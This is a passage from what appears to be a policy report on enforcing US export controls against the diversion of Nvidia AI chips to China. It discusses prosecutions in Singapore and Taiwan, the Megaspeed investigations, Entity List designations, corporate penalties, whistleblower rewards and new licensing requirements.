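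Russia's record therefore probably understates what Nvidia and the server makers could achieve by checking their customers. It is a better guide to the effect of arresting brokers, because brokers can set up new companies whatever they sell. But chip brokers depend more on lawful sellers than Li did. His network had a factory that could make some of the controlled graphite, while chip diverters have to get every server from someone who bought it lawfully or persuaded a lawful seller to supply it.

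## Suspects and companies beyond the reach of American courts

Many of the people who order and pay for diverted AI chips live in China, where buying them is not a crime. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and its law forbids handing over Chinese citizens to any foreign court. Hong Kong used to surrender suspects to the United States under an agreement that Washington suspended in 2020. American prosecutors therefore have to wait for these people to travel abroad, or hope that another government will prosecute them. The Commerce Department can also cut off their companies from American exports, which requires much less proof than a criminal conviction.

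### What an indictment does to someone abroad

An indicted suspect risks arrest when travelling abroad. In February 2014 British police arrested Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, at Heathrow airport. American prosecutors had accused him of supplying Iran with American-made pressure sensors used in enriching uranium. Britain extradited him that December, and an American court later sentenced him to nine years in prison. Prosecutors can keep charges sealed, so a suspect may not know about the risk.

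Most countries extradite people only for conduct that would also be a crime under their own law, and many transit countries have no equivalent of the American controls on AI chips. Prosecutors can sometimes get around this obstacle by charging fraud. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that Canada had no comparable sanctions against Iran. In 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the extradition case could proceed because deceiving a bank was fraud in Canada too.

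Meng spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver before American prosecutors agreed to suspend the case and she flew home. China detained two Canadians days after her arrest and released them when she left. A government in Southeast Asia that depends on trade with China might hesitate to arrest a Chinese executive at the request of the United States.

An indictment can also make the accused lose money and customers. Banks and manufacturers check names against public charges, and some will drop a customer rather than investigate further. American agents can seize dollars that pass through American banks, as they did with the missile supplier Karl Lee, though he kept trading for years. These measures have little effect on a financier who pays in yuan and holds no assets abroad.

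American courts generally cannot start a trial without the defendant, so a suspect who stays away avoids both conviction and prison. One of the Super Micro defendants was still at large seven months after the indictment. Suppose a financier in Shenzhen expects to make $5 million from a deal and would pay at most $2 million to avoid the lifelong trouble with travel and banks that an indictment would bring. Even certain indictment would not deter that person.

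Brokers are more exposed to arrest than financiers, because they have to travel abroad to meet suppliers, inspect warehouses and open accounts. But a broker who can no longer visit Singapore can send a colleague who hasn't been charged.

### Prosecutions in transit countries

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to obtain the goods. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about who would receive the servers they sold. Prosecutors valued the transactions at about $390 million. By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies with offences that each carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

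In a fraud case of this kind, the victim is the supplier. Prosecutors have to show that the buyer made a false statement, so their case is much weaker if the supplier never asked where the servers were going. The law in Singapore therefore works best when manufacturers question their customers and keep records of the answers.

Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime either, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). In August 2026 prosecutors in the port city of Keelung nevertheless charged nine people over an order for 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight are charged with breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth over money allegedly taken from a distributor (Stan, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, 2026).

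A Central News Agency report by 王 (2026), *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, describes the allegations. A company called Feihu claimed that the servers would go into a Taiwanese data centre, although the defendants knew that its power supply and internet connection could not support 130 of them. Nvidia requires a site inspection for orders of eight or more. One of its senior managers in Taiwan allegedly emailed his superiors that he had done the checks and asked them to approve the order.

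Feihu allegedly resold 74 of the servers for a profit of $21.2 million, or about $287,000 per server. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 directly to China, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The other 56 never left Taiwan. At the American prices implied by reports from late 2026, those 56 would have cost $32 million to $38 million, more than the profit on the 74. Prosecutors allege the money came from a Chinese company, so that company may bear the loss.

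In the same case, a sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary allegedly hinted to a colleague that he knew the colleague's servers were going to China. The colleague allegedly agreed to give him a share of the profit to keep the scheme secret. Super Micro says its cooperation with Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of both employees, who no longer work there.

Prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager. They asked the court to be lenient with two others who confessed and helped the investigation. The table compares the charges with those in Singapore and the United States.

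| | United States | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main charges in chip cases | Illegal export, smuggling, conspiracy | Fraud by false representation | Breach of trust, forgery |
| Maximum prison term for one offence | 20 years | 20 years | 5 years |
| Charged so far | 17 people, by the government's count | 4 people, 4 companies | 9 people, one only over a distributor's money |
| Is an unlicensed sale to China itself a crime? | Yes | No | Not as of June 2026 |

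Five years may still be enough to deter an employee. If the Nvidia manager had expected a tenth of the $21.2 million profit and valued the loss of his freedom and career at $10 million, the deal would have been worth taking only if his chance of being caught was below about 17 percent. Someone who put the same value on that loss but expected to keep the full profit would have accepted a chance of up to 68 percent.

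Taiwan acted faster than the United States usually has. Prosecutors charged the defendants 13 months after they allegedly made their plan in July 2025, compared with 29 months in the American Super Micro case. The investigation itself took three months, and the head of one company is still wanted, according to the broadcaster SETN's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026). Some of the speed was luck, because the coast guard came across the scheme while pursuing a drug case, according to SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026). Later smugglers may not be caught as quickly.

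Taiwan now wants to punish the export itself. Its economics ministry plans to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*. The penalty would be up to five years in prison, judging by Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The Keelung defendants already face sentences at least that long, but prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone betrayed an employer or forged a document, so they could also charge a seller who had deceived no one.

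Malaysia relies more on permits and official pressure. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. In November 2026 it urged data centre operators to cut links with seven companies that the United States had just blacklisted, according to The New Indian Express' *US targets chip smuggling to China after Huang's return to scandal-hit Nvidia* (2026). Such a request can remove a suspicious customer within days, but it doesn't send anyone to prison.

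These governments have their own reasons to act. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the United States threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Singapore and Malaysia want to keep attracting data centres, which need a steady supply of American chips. Their cooperation could weaken if the chips became less important to them or China offered something better.

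### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, has bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). That is almost twice the value of all the servers in the Super Micro case. Governments have investigated the company since 2024 without announcing charges against it.

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the American account. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents also inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

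Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers that companies had exported through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only through the BIS inspection on 24 June. The police interviewed Huang that day and took her passport.

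To prove a false declaration, the police had to establish where the servers ended up, so they asked the United States and the destination countries for help. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that Super Micro, which had information the police needed, cooperated only to a limited extent, and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI from September 2025 onwards brought little help. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore.

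Huang had therefore been unable to leave Singapore on that passport for eight months. The United States has an extradition treaty with Singapore, and American investigators had interviewed her on the first day, but the United States announced no charges. The obstacle in this case seems to have been evidence spread across several countries, not the suspect's location. Even a willing foreign government may fail if American agencies don't share what they know, as German prosecutors found with the Khan network.

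Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the inquiry began. They may be avoiding arrest or may simply live elsewhere. Most of Megaspeed's executives were reportedly based in China, according to a letter by Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, summarising a New York Times investigation.

Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that verifiable evidence does not support the press reports, according to The Korea Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left firm in August 2025* (2026). It has hired outside lawyers to review its compliance with American export controls. According to Cotton's letter, American officials found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Unused chips are suspicious at a company that rents out computing power, but these had not gone to China.

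Accounts also differ on how the American inquiry proceeded. In a letter on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) website, opposition lawmakers cited reports that Commerce suspended its investigation after Nvidia contacted officials. The two departments say the investigation was transferred to the Justice Department, and that they published their timeline partly to correct inaccurate reports. Interest in the case grew in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive briefly resigned.

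Megaspeed's purchases from Nvidia stopped in the summer of 2025, before anyone had been charged. Nvidia says it chose to stop selling. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed stopped ordering once Malaysian and Singaporean officials began cracking down on smuggling. The timing suggests that official attention mattered in either case, since Nvidia acted within weeks of receiving the request for records. Investigators may sometimes disrupt a large buyer by asking questions, long before they could win a trial.

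### Blacklisting a company without proving a crime

On 23 November 2026 BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted controlled chips and that it will take legal action.

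The government needs much less evidence for a listing than for a conviction. It must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activity against American interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company by majority vote but remove one only unanimously (Federal Register, 2025). The company gets no hearing before it is listed.

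This makes a listing useful where witnesses and records are abroad. BIS could act on suspicion that the chips had been diverted, while Singapore's police needed proof of where they went. The day after BIS listed the firms, Malaysia was asking data centres to drop them. American prosecutors could not have achieved that so quickly by indicting one executive.

But the low standard of proof weakens the threat. A company that fears being listed whether or not it breaks the rules has less reason to obey them. Companies can learn from a conviction what conduct to avoid, but BIS has not disclosed which chips, if any, it thinks Megaspeed diverted. BIS could reduce this problem by publishing more of its evidence, although that might harm the criminal investigation.

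BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it, so the listing blocked few sales that Nvidia would otherwise have made. It may still have stopped purchases from resellers. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that listed firms also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already own, which matters to a company with billions of dollars' worth of servers.

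Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but that "commerce has the pen". Senator Pete Ricketts, who had pushed for the listing, wants Commerce to explain the delay. Prosecutors sometimes ask for a delay to avoid alerting suspects, but Megaspeed's chief executive had known about the investigation since June 2025.

Huawei is a better example of what a listing can do to a large company. BIS listed it in May 2019, but its revenue still grew by 19 percent that year, partly because many foreign suppliers could keep selling to it. The listing did serious damage only after the United States extended the restrictions in 2020 to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, though Huawei had also sold its budget phone brand. Huawei spent several years building alternatives to the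 suppliers it had lost, and by 2024 its revenue had recovered almost to its 2020 level.

The listing should hurt Megaspeed's supply immediately. American rules already cover Nvidia chips wherever they are made, so a buyer of those chips has fewer alternatives than Huawei had in 2019. But Megaspeed's Chinese customers can order through someone else.

### Listed companies under new names

A company can avoid a listing by using a name that isn't on the list, as Karl Lee did for years through front companies. BIS recorded "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed's Singaporean and Thai companies, so sellers who check the list will recognise the old name as well as the current one, but not any new name the companies adopt.

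Sometimes a listed company does not need a new name, because its subsidiaries remain free to trade. BIS listed Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed's chips passed through an Inspur subsidiary. BIS has postponed a plan that would close this gap by covering subsidiaries automatically.

A listed company can also obtain chips through one that appears independent. In 2024 the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside an AI processor from Huawei, which had been on the Entity List for five years. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, but in January 2025 BIS listed it along with 15 related companies, two of them in Singapore.

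Listing whole groups of companies makes it harder for them to evade controls by changing names. In 2024 BIS also listed eight Hong Kong addresses where many shell companies had registered, so a seller needs a licence to supply any company at those addresses, whatever its name. This makes starting again only slightly harder, since a shell company's owner can rent another office.

Even licensing officials may not know who a buyer really is. In a letter on the Senate Finance Committee website, lawmakers allege that Commerce approved chip sales to Chinese "cutout" companies that had no physical presence at their listed addresses. If that is true, BIS failed to do checks that it expects exporters to do.

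A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) wants Taiwan to review companies that the United States listed before 2022, because Taiwan's own controls may miss some of them. The researcher advises against copying every American listing automatically. If Taiwan did so, a Taiwanese firm might lose business over suspicions that its own government had never examined.

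Large chip buyers should find it harder to return under a new name than Lee did, because a new company that orders thousands of servers has to explain where it will put them and who will pay. But the Keelung indictment suggests that a new buyer can win suppliers' approval quickly. Feihu allegedly took control of a Japanese company in February 2025, and by July the company was on Nvidia's list of approved buyers and planning the exports. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after the site inspection, and Inspur's subsidiaries two years after Inspur itself. As long as suppliers approve new companies in months and BIS takes years to list them, a well-connected diverter can keep buying chips through companies that aren't yet listed.

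## Penalties on manufacturers, resellers and banks

A diverter can keep changing company names but must still buy from one of the few firms that lawfully sell AI servers. The government could therefore punish careless sellers instead of pursuing smugglers, and rely on sellers to screen their customers.

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analysed this strategy, known as gatekeeper liability, in 1986. He argued that it makes sense under four conditions:

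1. Punishing wrongdoers directly does not deter enough of them.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to intervene.
3. A gatekeeper's refusal really stops the wrongdoing, because the wrongdoer cannot go to someone else.
4. The law can get gatekeepers to detect wrongdoing at a reasonable cost.

AI chips seem to meet the first two conditions. A diverter who keeps most of the markup can rationally accept a substantial risk of prison, and a seller earns as much from a server that ends up in China as from any other. The third depends on the firm, since Nvidia can shut a buyer out of most of the market, but a buyer whom one reseller refuses can try another. The fourth is the hardest to judge, because good forgeries deceive honest sellers and careful checks cost money.

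### What a firm has to know

Civil liability is strictest for the company that makes the illegal export. If it ships a controlled item without the required licence, BIS can fine it even if nobody there realised it needed one. Applied Materials (2026) blamed its shipments to China on a "misunderstanding" of the rules but still paid the maximum penalty.

In a typical diversion case, the manufacturer lawfully sells servers to a company in, say, Malaysia, which then illegally exports them to China. To fine the manufacturer, BIS generally has to show that the manufacturer acted knowing that a violation had occurred or was about to occur. The regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, which BIS can infer when a firm ignores the facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

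A seller who notices a warning sign therefore has to look into it before shipping. In May 2025 BIS published warning signs specific to AI chips, including a data centre without enough power or cooling to run the chips its owner has ordered. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that the Keelung case involved such a data centre.

Banks have a similar duty. In October 2024 BIS told them that financing a deal they know involves an export violation is itself a violation.

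A criminal conviction requires proof that the company acted wilfully, which broadly means someone acting for it knew the conduct was illegal. American law holds companies responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. One sales manager's knowledge can therefore be enough to convict an employer, although prosecutors often do not charge a company that cooperates.

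### What the fines have cost

BIS imposed its largest recent penalty on Applied Materials, which had tested the limits of the export rules. The company partly built ion implanters, which embed atoms in silicon wafers, in the United States. Its Korean subsidiary finished them and sent them to SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer that BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2020. Applied Materials argued that assembly in Korea made the machines foreign products.

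BIS rejected that theory and found evidence of active evasion after it wrote to the company in 2020, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). BIS counted 56 illegal shipments or attempted shipments. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action. The responsible compliance staff and senior executives no longer work at Applied Materials, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

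Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025. It admitted that employees had transferred chip design technology to a Chinese university that the United States links to simulations of nuclear explosions, Gerut reports. Cadence paid BIS $95 million, and about $140 million in total after the Justice and Commerce departments credited part of each other's penalties.

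Bosch sold sensors and software to Huawei for four years without the required licences. It disclosed the sales itself and paid a $36 million penalty in June 2026. The table compares these penalties with the illegal sales and the companies' annual revenue. It adds Seagate, a hard drive maker that received BIS's largest stand-alone penalty in 2023, also over sales to Huawei.

| Company | Illegal sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of those sales | Penalty as a share of annual revenue |
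|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.3 | 4% |
| Cadence, 2025 | About $45 million | About $140 million | 3.1 | 3% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 | 0.9% |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 | 0.04% |

Applied Materials could pay its fine from about three days of revenue, and Bosch from about three hours. But a company deciding whether to make a doubtful sale should compare the fine with the profit on that sale, not with its whole revenue. If it keeps the profit, the sale pays on average only when

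chance of a fine < profit ÷ fine

Applied Materials keeps a little under half of its revenue after production costs, so it probably made about $60 million on the SMIC machines. If the chance of a fine was above roughly 24 percent, the company should have expected to lose money on those sales. A server maker that earns 10 cents on each dollar of sales, as Super Micro roughly does, should refuse a doubtful order if the chance of the maximum fine is above 5 percent. For a chip maker that earns 70 cents, the threshold is 35 percent.

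In theory, then, the existing maximum penalty should already deter server makers, even at the lowest estimate of how much smuggling prosecutors have reached. Nvidia has even less reason to risk a penalty while it can sell its chips to someone else at the same price. If doubtful sales still go through, it may be for reasons other than company profit. Sales staff can earn bonuses or bribes on an order while their employer bears the fine, and a seller deceived by a customer may never be fined.

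The four penalties in the table punished companies for selling to restricted buyers, either directly or through a subsidiary, and not for diversion by their customers. BIS came closer to punishing a company for a customer's diversion with Exyte, which builds chip factories. According to Peters, Exyte paid $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers to listed companies.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may face a $1 billion fine after Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of its AI chips through front companies, according to the *Issue Brief* on whistleblower legislation from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group. A fine that large on a deceived supplier would give other manufacturers a strong reason to examine their customers.

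Congress may raise the maximum fine. Representative Keith Self's bill would allow fines of up to four times the value of a transaction (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). That would halve the thresholds in the examples above. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 and voted by the same margin to give the government ten years to bring export cases (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). The longer period may matter more, because investigators often learn about diversion years after it happened.

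The Departments of Commerce and Justice say monetary penalties have increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. They are presumably comparing recent penalties with a year of low penalties, such as 2024, because Seagate's $300 million fine came under Biden.

### Credit for confessing

BIS halves the starting point for a penalty if the company reported the violation itself. The guidelines set these upper limits for $100 million of illegal sales, based on a table in Covington's *US Commerce Department Continues Revising Export Controls Enforcement and Voluntary Disclosure Policies* (2024).

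| | Company disclosed it | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $50 million | $100 million |
| Egregious case | $100 million | $200 million |

Bosch's fine was exactly half the value of its sales, which matches an ordinary case that the company disclosed. The Justice Department also declined to prosecute Bosch, its National Security Division's first such decision under a department-wide policy that rewards disclosure. Bosch agreed to give up $11.4 million in profits, though the authorities counted part of that towards the fine, according to the Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

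The best evidence that offers of immunity work comes from price-fixing cartels. Since 1993 the Justice Department has promised immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The economist Nathan Miller fitted a model to 20 years of American cartel cases and estimated that the policy raised the rate of detection by 62 percent and cut the formation of new cartels by 59 percent. Nobody observes undetected cartels, so both figures depend heavily on his model.

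In a laboratory experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, leniency deterred people from forming cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Paying people to report cartels worked better and brought prices down to the competitive level.

Export violators don't always have the incentive to confess first that cartel members have. Bosch, for example, had no partner in its violation that might have reported it first. A diversion scheme with a reseller, a forwarder and an insider is more like a cartel, since any of them can expose the others. But a front company has little to gain from leniency, because its owner can abandon it.

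### Whether punishing companies reduces crime

Researchers know less about corporate crime than about burglary, partly because no survey counts undetected corporate offences. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) identified 265 eligible studies of laws, inspections and punishments, and called the overall results "inconclusive". Punishment was generally associated with less offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. Studies without control variables found stronger deterrence, so part of the apparent benefit may be due to weak study design.

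In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues analysed 80 estimates from 58 studies. Their clearest result was that combined measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect on companies, and the results varied between studies. They recommend regular inspections with some industry education, alongside other measures.

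A combination could work because each measure makes up for the weaknesses of the others, or because governments combine measures when they are serious about a problem. The studies cannot fully separate these explanations. The evidence organisation 3ie has high confidence in the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the 2016 version by Schell-Busey and colleagues.

The 2014 review also found that punishing companies was associated with significantly less financial crime, while one set of estimates linked punishing individuals to more. Simpson and colleagues present this only as a hint. It comes from comparisons at a single point in time, and a second set of estimates for individuals showed a deterrent effect that was not statistically significant. Still, the review does not support the idea that arrest deters managers more than fines deter companies.

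Newer work suggests that publicity can greatly increase the effect of a fine. The economist Matthew Johnson studied an American workplace safety agency that issued press releases about penalties above a set amount. He compared workplaces with penalties just above that amount to workplaces with penalties just below it. After a press release, similar workplaces nearby had 73 percent fewer violations. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release.

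Export penalties may have a smaller effect than safety penalties, because an honest employer can fix a safety violation more easily than an honest seller can detect a deceptive customer. But the chip trade has few large sellers, and their lawyers presumably read every BIS settlement.

### The threat to banks that served Russia

The strongest recent test of pressure on gatekeepers involved banks. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury did not have to show that a bank knew what a payment was for. In June 2024 it extended the threat to dealings with nearly everyone it had sanctioned under its main Russia programme.

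The threat was powerful because a bank earns little from any one payment and can lose far more. Suppose a bank earns $100,000 for handling a $10 million payment and values its access to dollars at $1 billion. It should refuse the payment if the chance of losing that access is above 1 in 10,000.

Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began delaying or refusing Russian payments within weeks. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier. China's fell by about 16 percent in March, their first drop since 2022. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese exports of the goods most useful to Russian weapons makers fell from more than $600 million in December 2023 to around $300 million a month in the spring.

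The effect on ordinary trade did not last, and China's total exports to Russia rose by about 4 percent in 2024. Sales of high-priority goods stayed lower, at about $320 million a month in the first half of 2025. But measuring from December 2023 exaggerates the fall because that month was a peak, and Washington also sanctioned hundreds of companies in early 2024. The order probably caused much of the initial drop, but it is not known how much of the later difference it explains.

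Russian importers found other ways to pay. They used small Chinese banks with no American business, hired intermediaries in third countries, and offset debts against one another so that less money crossed the border. Some turned to barter or cryptocurrency. These methods cost more and took longer, so the threat of sanctions still hampered the trade after it stopped blocking most payments. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan for helping Russia evade sanctions, which showed that it would carry out the threat and that some banks had been willing to take the risk.

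A similar order for AI chips would be hard to enforce because banks in Malaysia or Singapore would see a local cloud company paying an American server maker, as they would in a lawful purchase. The Chinese customer's payment would reveal the scheme, but a Chinese bank may handle it in yuan. Threatening China's largest banks would also risk serious financial disruption and retaliation, and governments in Southeast Asia might resent it.

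Banks could still notice some schemes. A bank that had to explain to regulators why Hsu's Texas company was receiving so much money from China might have closed the company's account.

### Paying people to report violations

Employees and business partners often know about diversion before officials do. A large enough reward might have persuaded the sales manager in the Keelung case to report the scheme instead of allegedly taking a share of the profit.

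The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people whose original information leads to a fine. A report would move through the following steps:

1. Someone reports a suspected violation, through a secure website or anonymously. Foreigners can claim a reward, but anyone on the Entity List cannot.
2. The Commerce Department decides within 60 days whether the report is credible, and opens a formal investigation if it is.
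3. If the government collects a fine as a result, the department may pay the person 10 to 30 percent of it.
4. A person whose employer retaliates can sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

Compliance staff and internal auditors generally cannot claim a reward for what they learn at work unless they reported it internally at least 120 days earlier or reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation. The 120-day wait gives companies a chance to act on a problem before their compliance staff can earn money by reporting it.

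The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 a month earlier. In June Representative Kean drafted the scheme as an amendment. According to the amendment's text, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), the scheme may encourage firms to police themselves. In early December Congress was still considering new restrictions on chip sales, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

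The maximum fine on $510 million worth of diverted servers would be just over $1 billion, so a person who exposed such a scheme could receive $100 million to $300 million if the government collected the full fine. But if the only defendant were a front company with $500,000 in the bank, the reward would be at most $150,000. The bill therefore gives people a much stronger reason to report a server maker than to report a broker, which fits the gatekeeper view.

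IAPS replies that many relevant companies have American assets, and that anonymous tips already work, since one led to Singapore's arrests in 2025.

The bill copies the SEC whistleblower program that Congress created in 2010. IAPS credits that program with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties, based on reports from over 130 countries. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that the 2010 law newly exposed to whistleblowers with companies already exposed under state laws. Accounting fraud became 12 to 22 percent less likely at the newly exposed companies. This is unusually good evidence of general deterrence, because the study includes companies that nobody had reported.

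It also shows how much work a reward scheme creates. In its 2024 fiscal year the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and paid 47 people a total of $255 million. If BIS received a tenth as many tips, its staff would have to review about seven a day. The bill lets the Commerce Secretary bar people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible, and lets BIS use money from the resulting fines to review reports. Those fines would arrive years after the first tips, so until then BIS would have to pay for the scheme from its existing budget.

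### Lawful customers and wilful ignorance

A company that faces heavy penalties for selling to a diverter, but loses little by refusing an honest customer, will turn away some honest customers. Banks did this in 2024 when they held up Russian payments for ordinary goods as well as military ones. Chip sellers would be most likely to refuse new companies in Southeast Asia, especially those with Chinese owners or staff. Some of these would be front companies, but others would be real data centres that might then buy Chinese chips. Nobody seems to have counted such refusals, so it is hard to weigh them against the diversion that stricter sellers would prevent.

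Small resellers may also break the rules because they don't understand them. Bosch has far more resources than a typical distributor, yet the Justice Department found that its trade compliance staff were poorly equipped to interpret the rule they broke. Penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has voted 39 to 5 to approve a bill to help companies comply.

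Larger fines could also strengthen the incentive that Grunewald and Fist see for firms to know as little as possible. A manufacturer can reduce its legal risk by selling through distributors and asking them only for a signed declaration. Investigating its customers would give it records that prosecutors could use against it. The reduced penalty for disclosing violations offsets this incentive only if the company expects officials to find out anyway.

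The Bosch case shows that ignorance is not always a defence. Other companies had raised the possibility that the rule applied to their products or equipment, but Bosch kept selling to Huawei. Peters said Bosch would have avoided the violations if it had shown the "increased vigilance" that BIS expects (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026).

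Private lawsuits could add to the pressure. Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks have sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser in Texas, arguing that the companies failed to keep their parts out of Russian weapons. According to Gerut, the manufacturers replied that they did not make the sales. The same distance from the final buyer protects chip makers from BIS. If courts accept the defence, companies will still have a reason to sell through intermediaries.

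Public embarrassment may change a company's behaviour faster than courts or fines. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it was expanding its export control programmes, in the same week its chief executive was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). A promise made under that pressure may weaken once attention moves on. Congress could instead require sellers to check where servers are after delivery, and protect those that do so honestly from the harshest penalties. Sellers would then gain nothing by not knowing where their servers went, but officials would need some way to tell real checks from sham ones, such as a visit to a warehouse full of dummy servers.

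## Licences, inspections and location checks

Officials can make diversion harder without relying on the fear of prison. They can require a licence to export chips to risky countries, visit the data centres that ordered them, or require the chips to report their approximate location. These measures also help prosecutors, because agents can use a false application or a missing server to work out whom to investigate.

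### Licences for five more countries

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule exempts buyers if they or their parent companies are headquartered in the United States. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

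Before the rule, a supplier shipping to a Malaysian-owned company judged the buyer's documents on its own. Now BIS can ask where the servers will go, check the building and refuse the sale. If the data centre named in the licence application has no room for the servers, prosecutors may also be able to charge the applicant with lying to the government without tracing any chips to China.

The table shows how the rule would have applied to earlier cases, going by the destinations and routes in the allegations.

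| Case | Stated destination or alleged route | Would the new rule have required a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | A company in Southeast Asia | Yes, if the company was in one of the four listed countries there |
| Thailand orders | Thailand | Yes |
| Megaspeed | Singapore and Malaysia | Yes |
| Janford Realtor | Malaysia and Thailand | Yes |
| Earthmade Computer | Malaysia and Singapore | Yes |
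| Hao Global | United States, Malaysia and Thailand | Only for exports to Malaysia or Thailand |
| Keelung | Taiwan | Not for the original sale |

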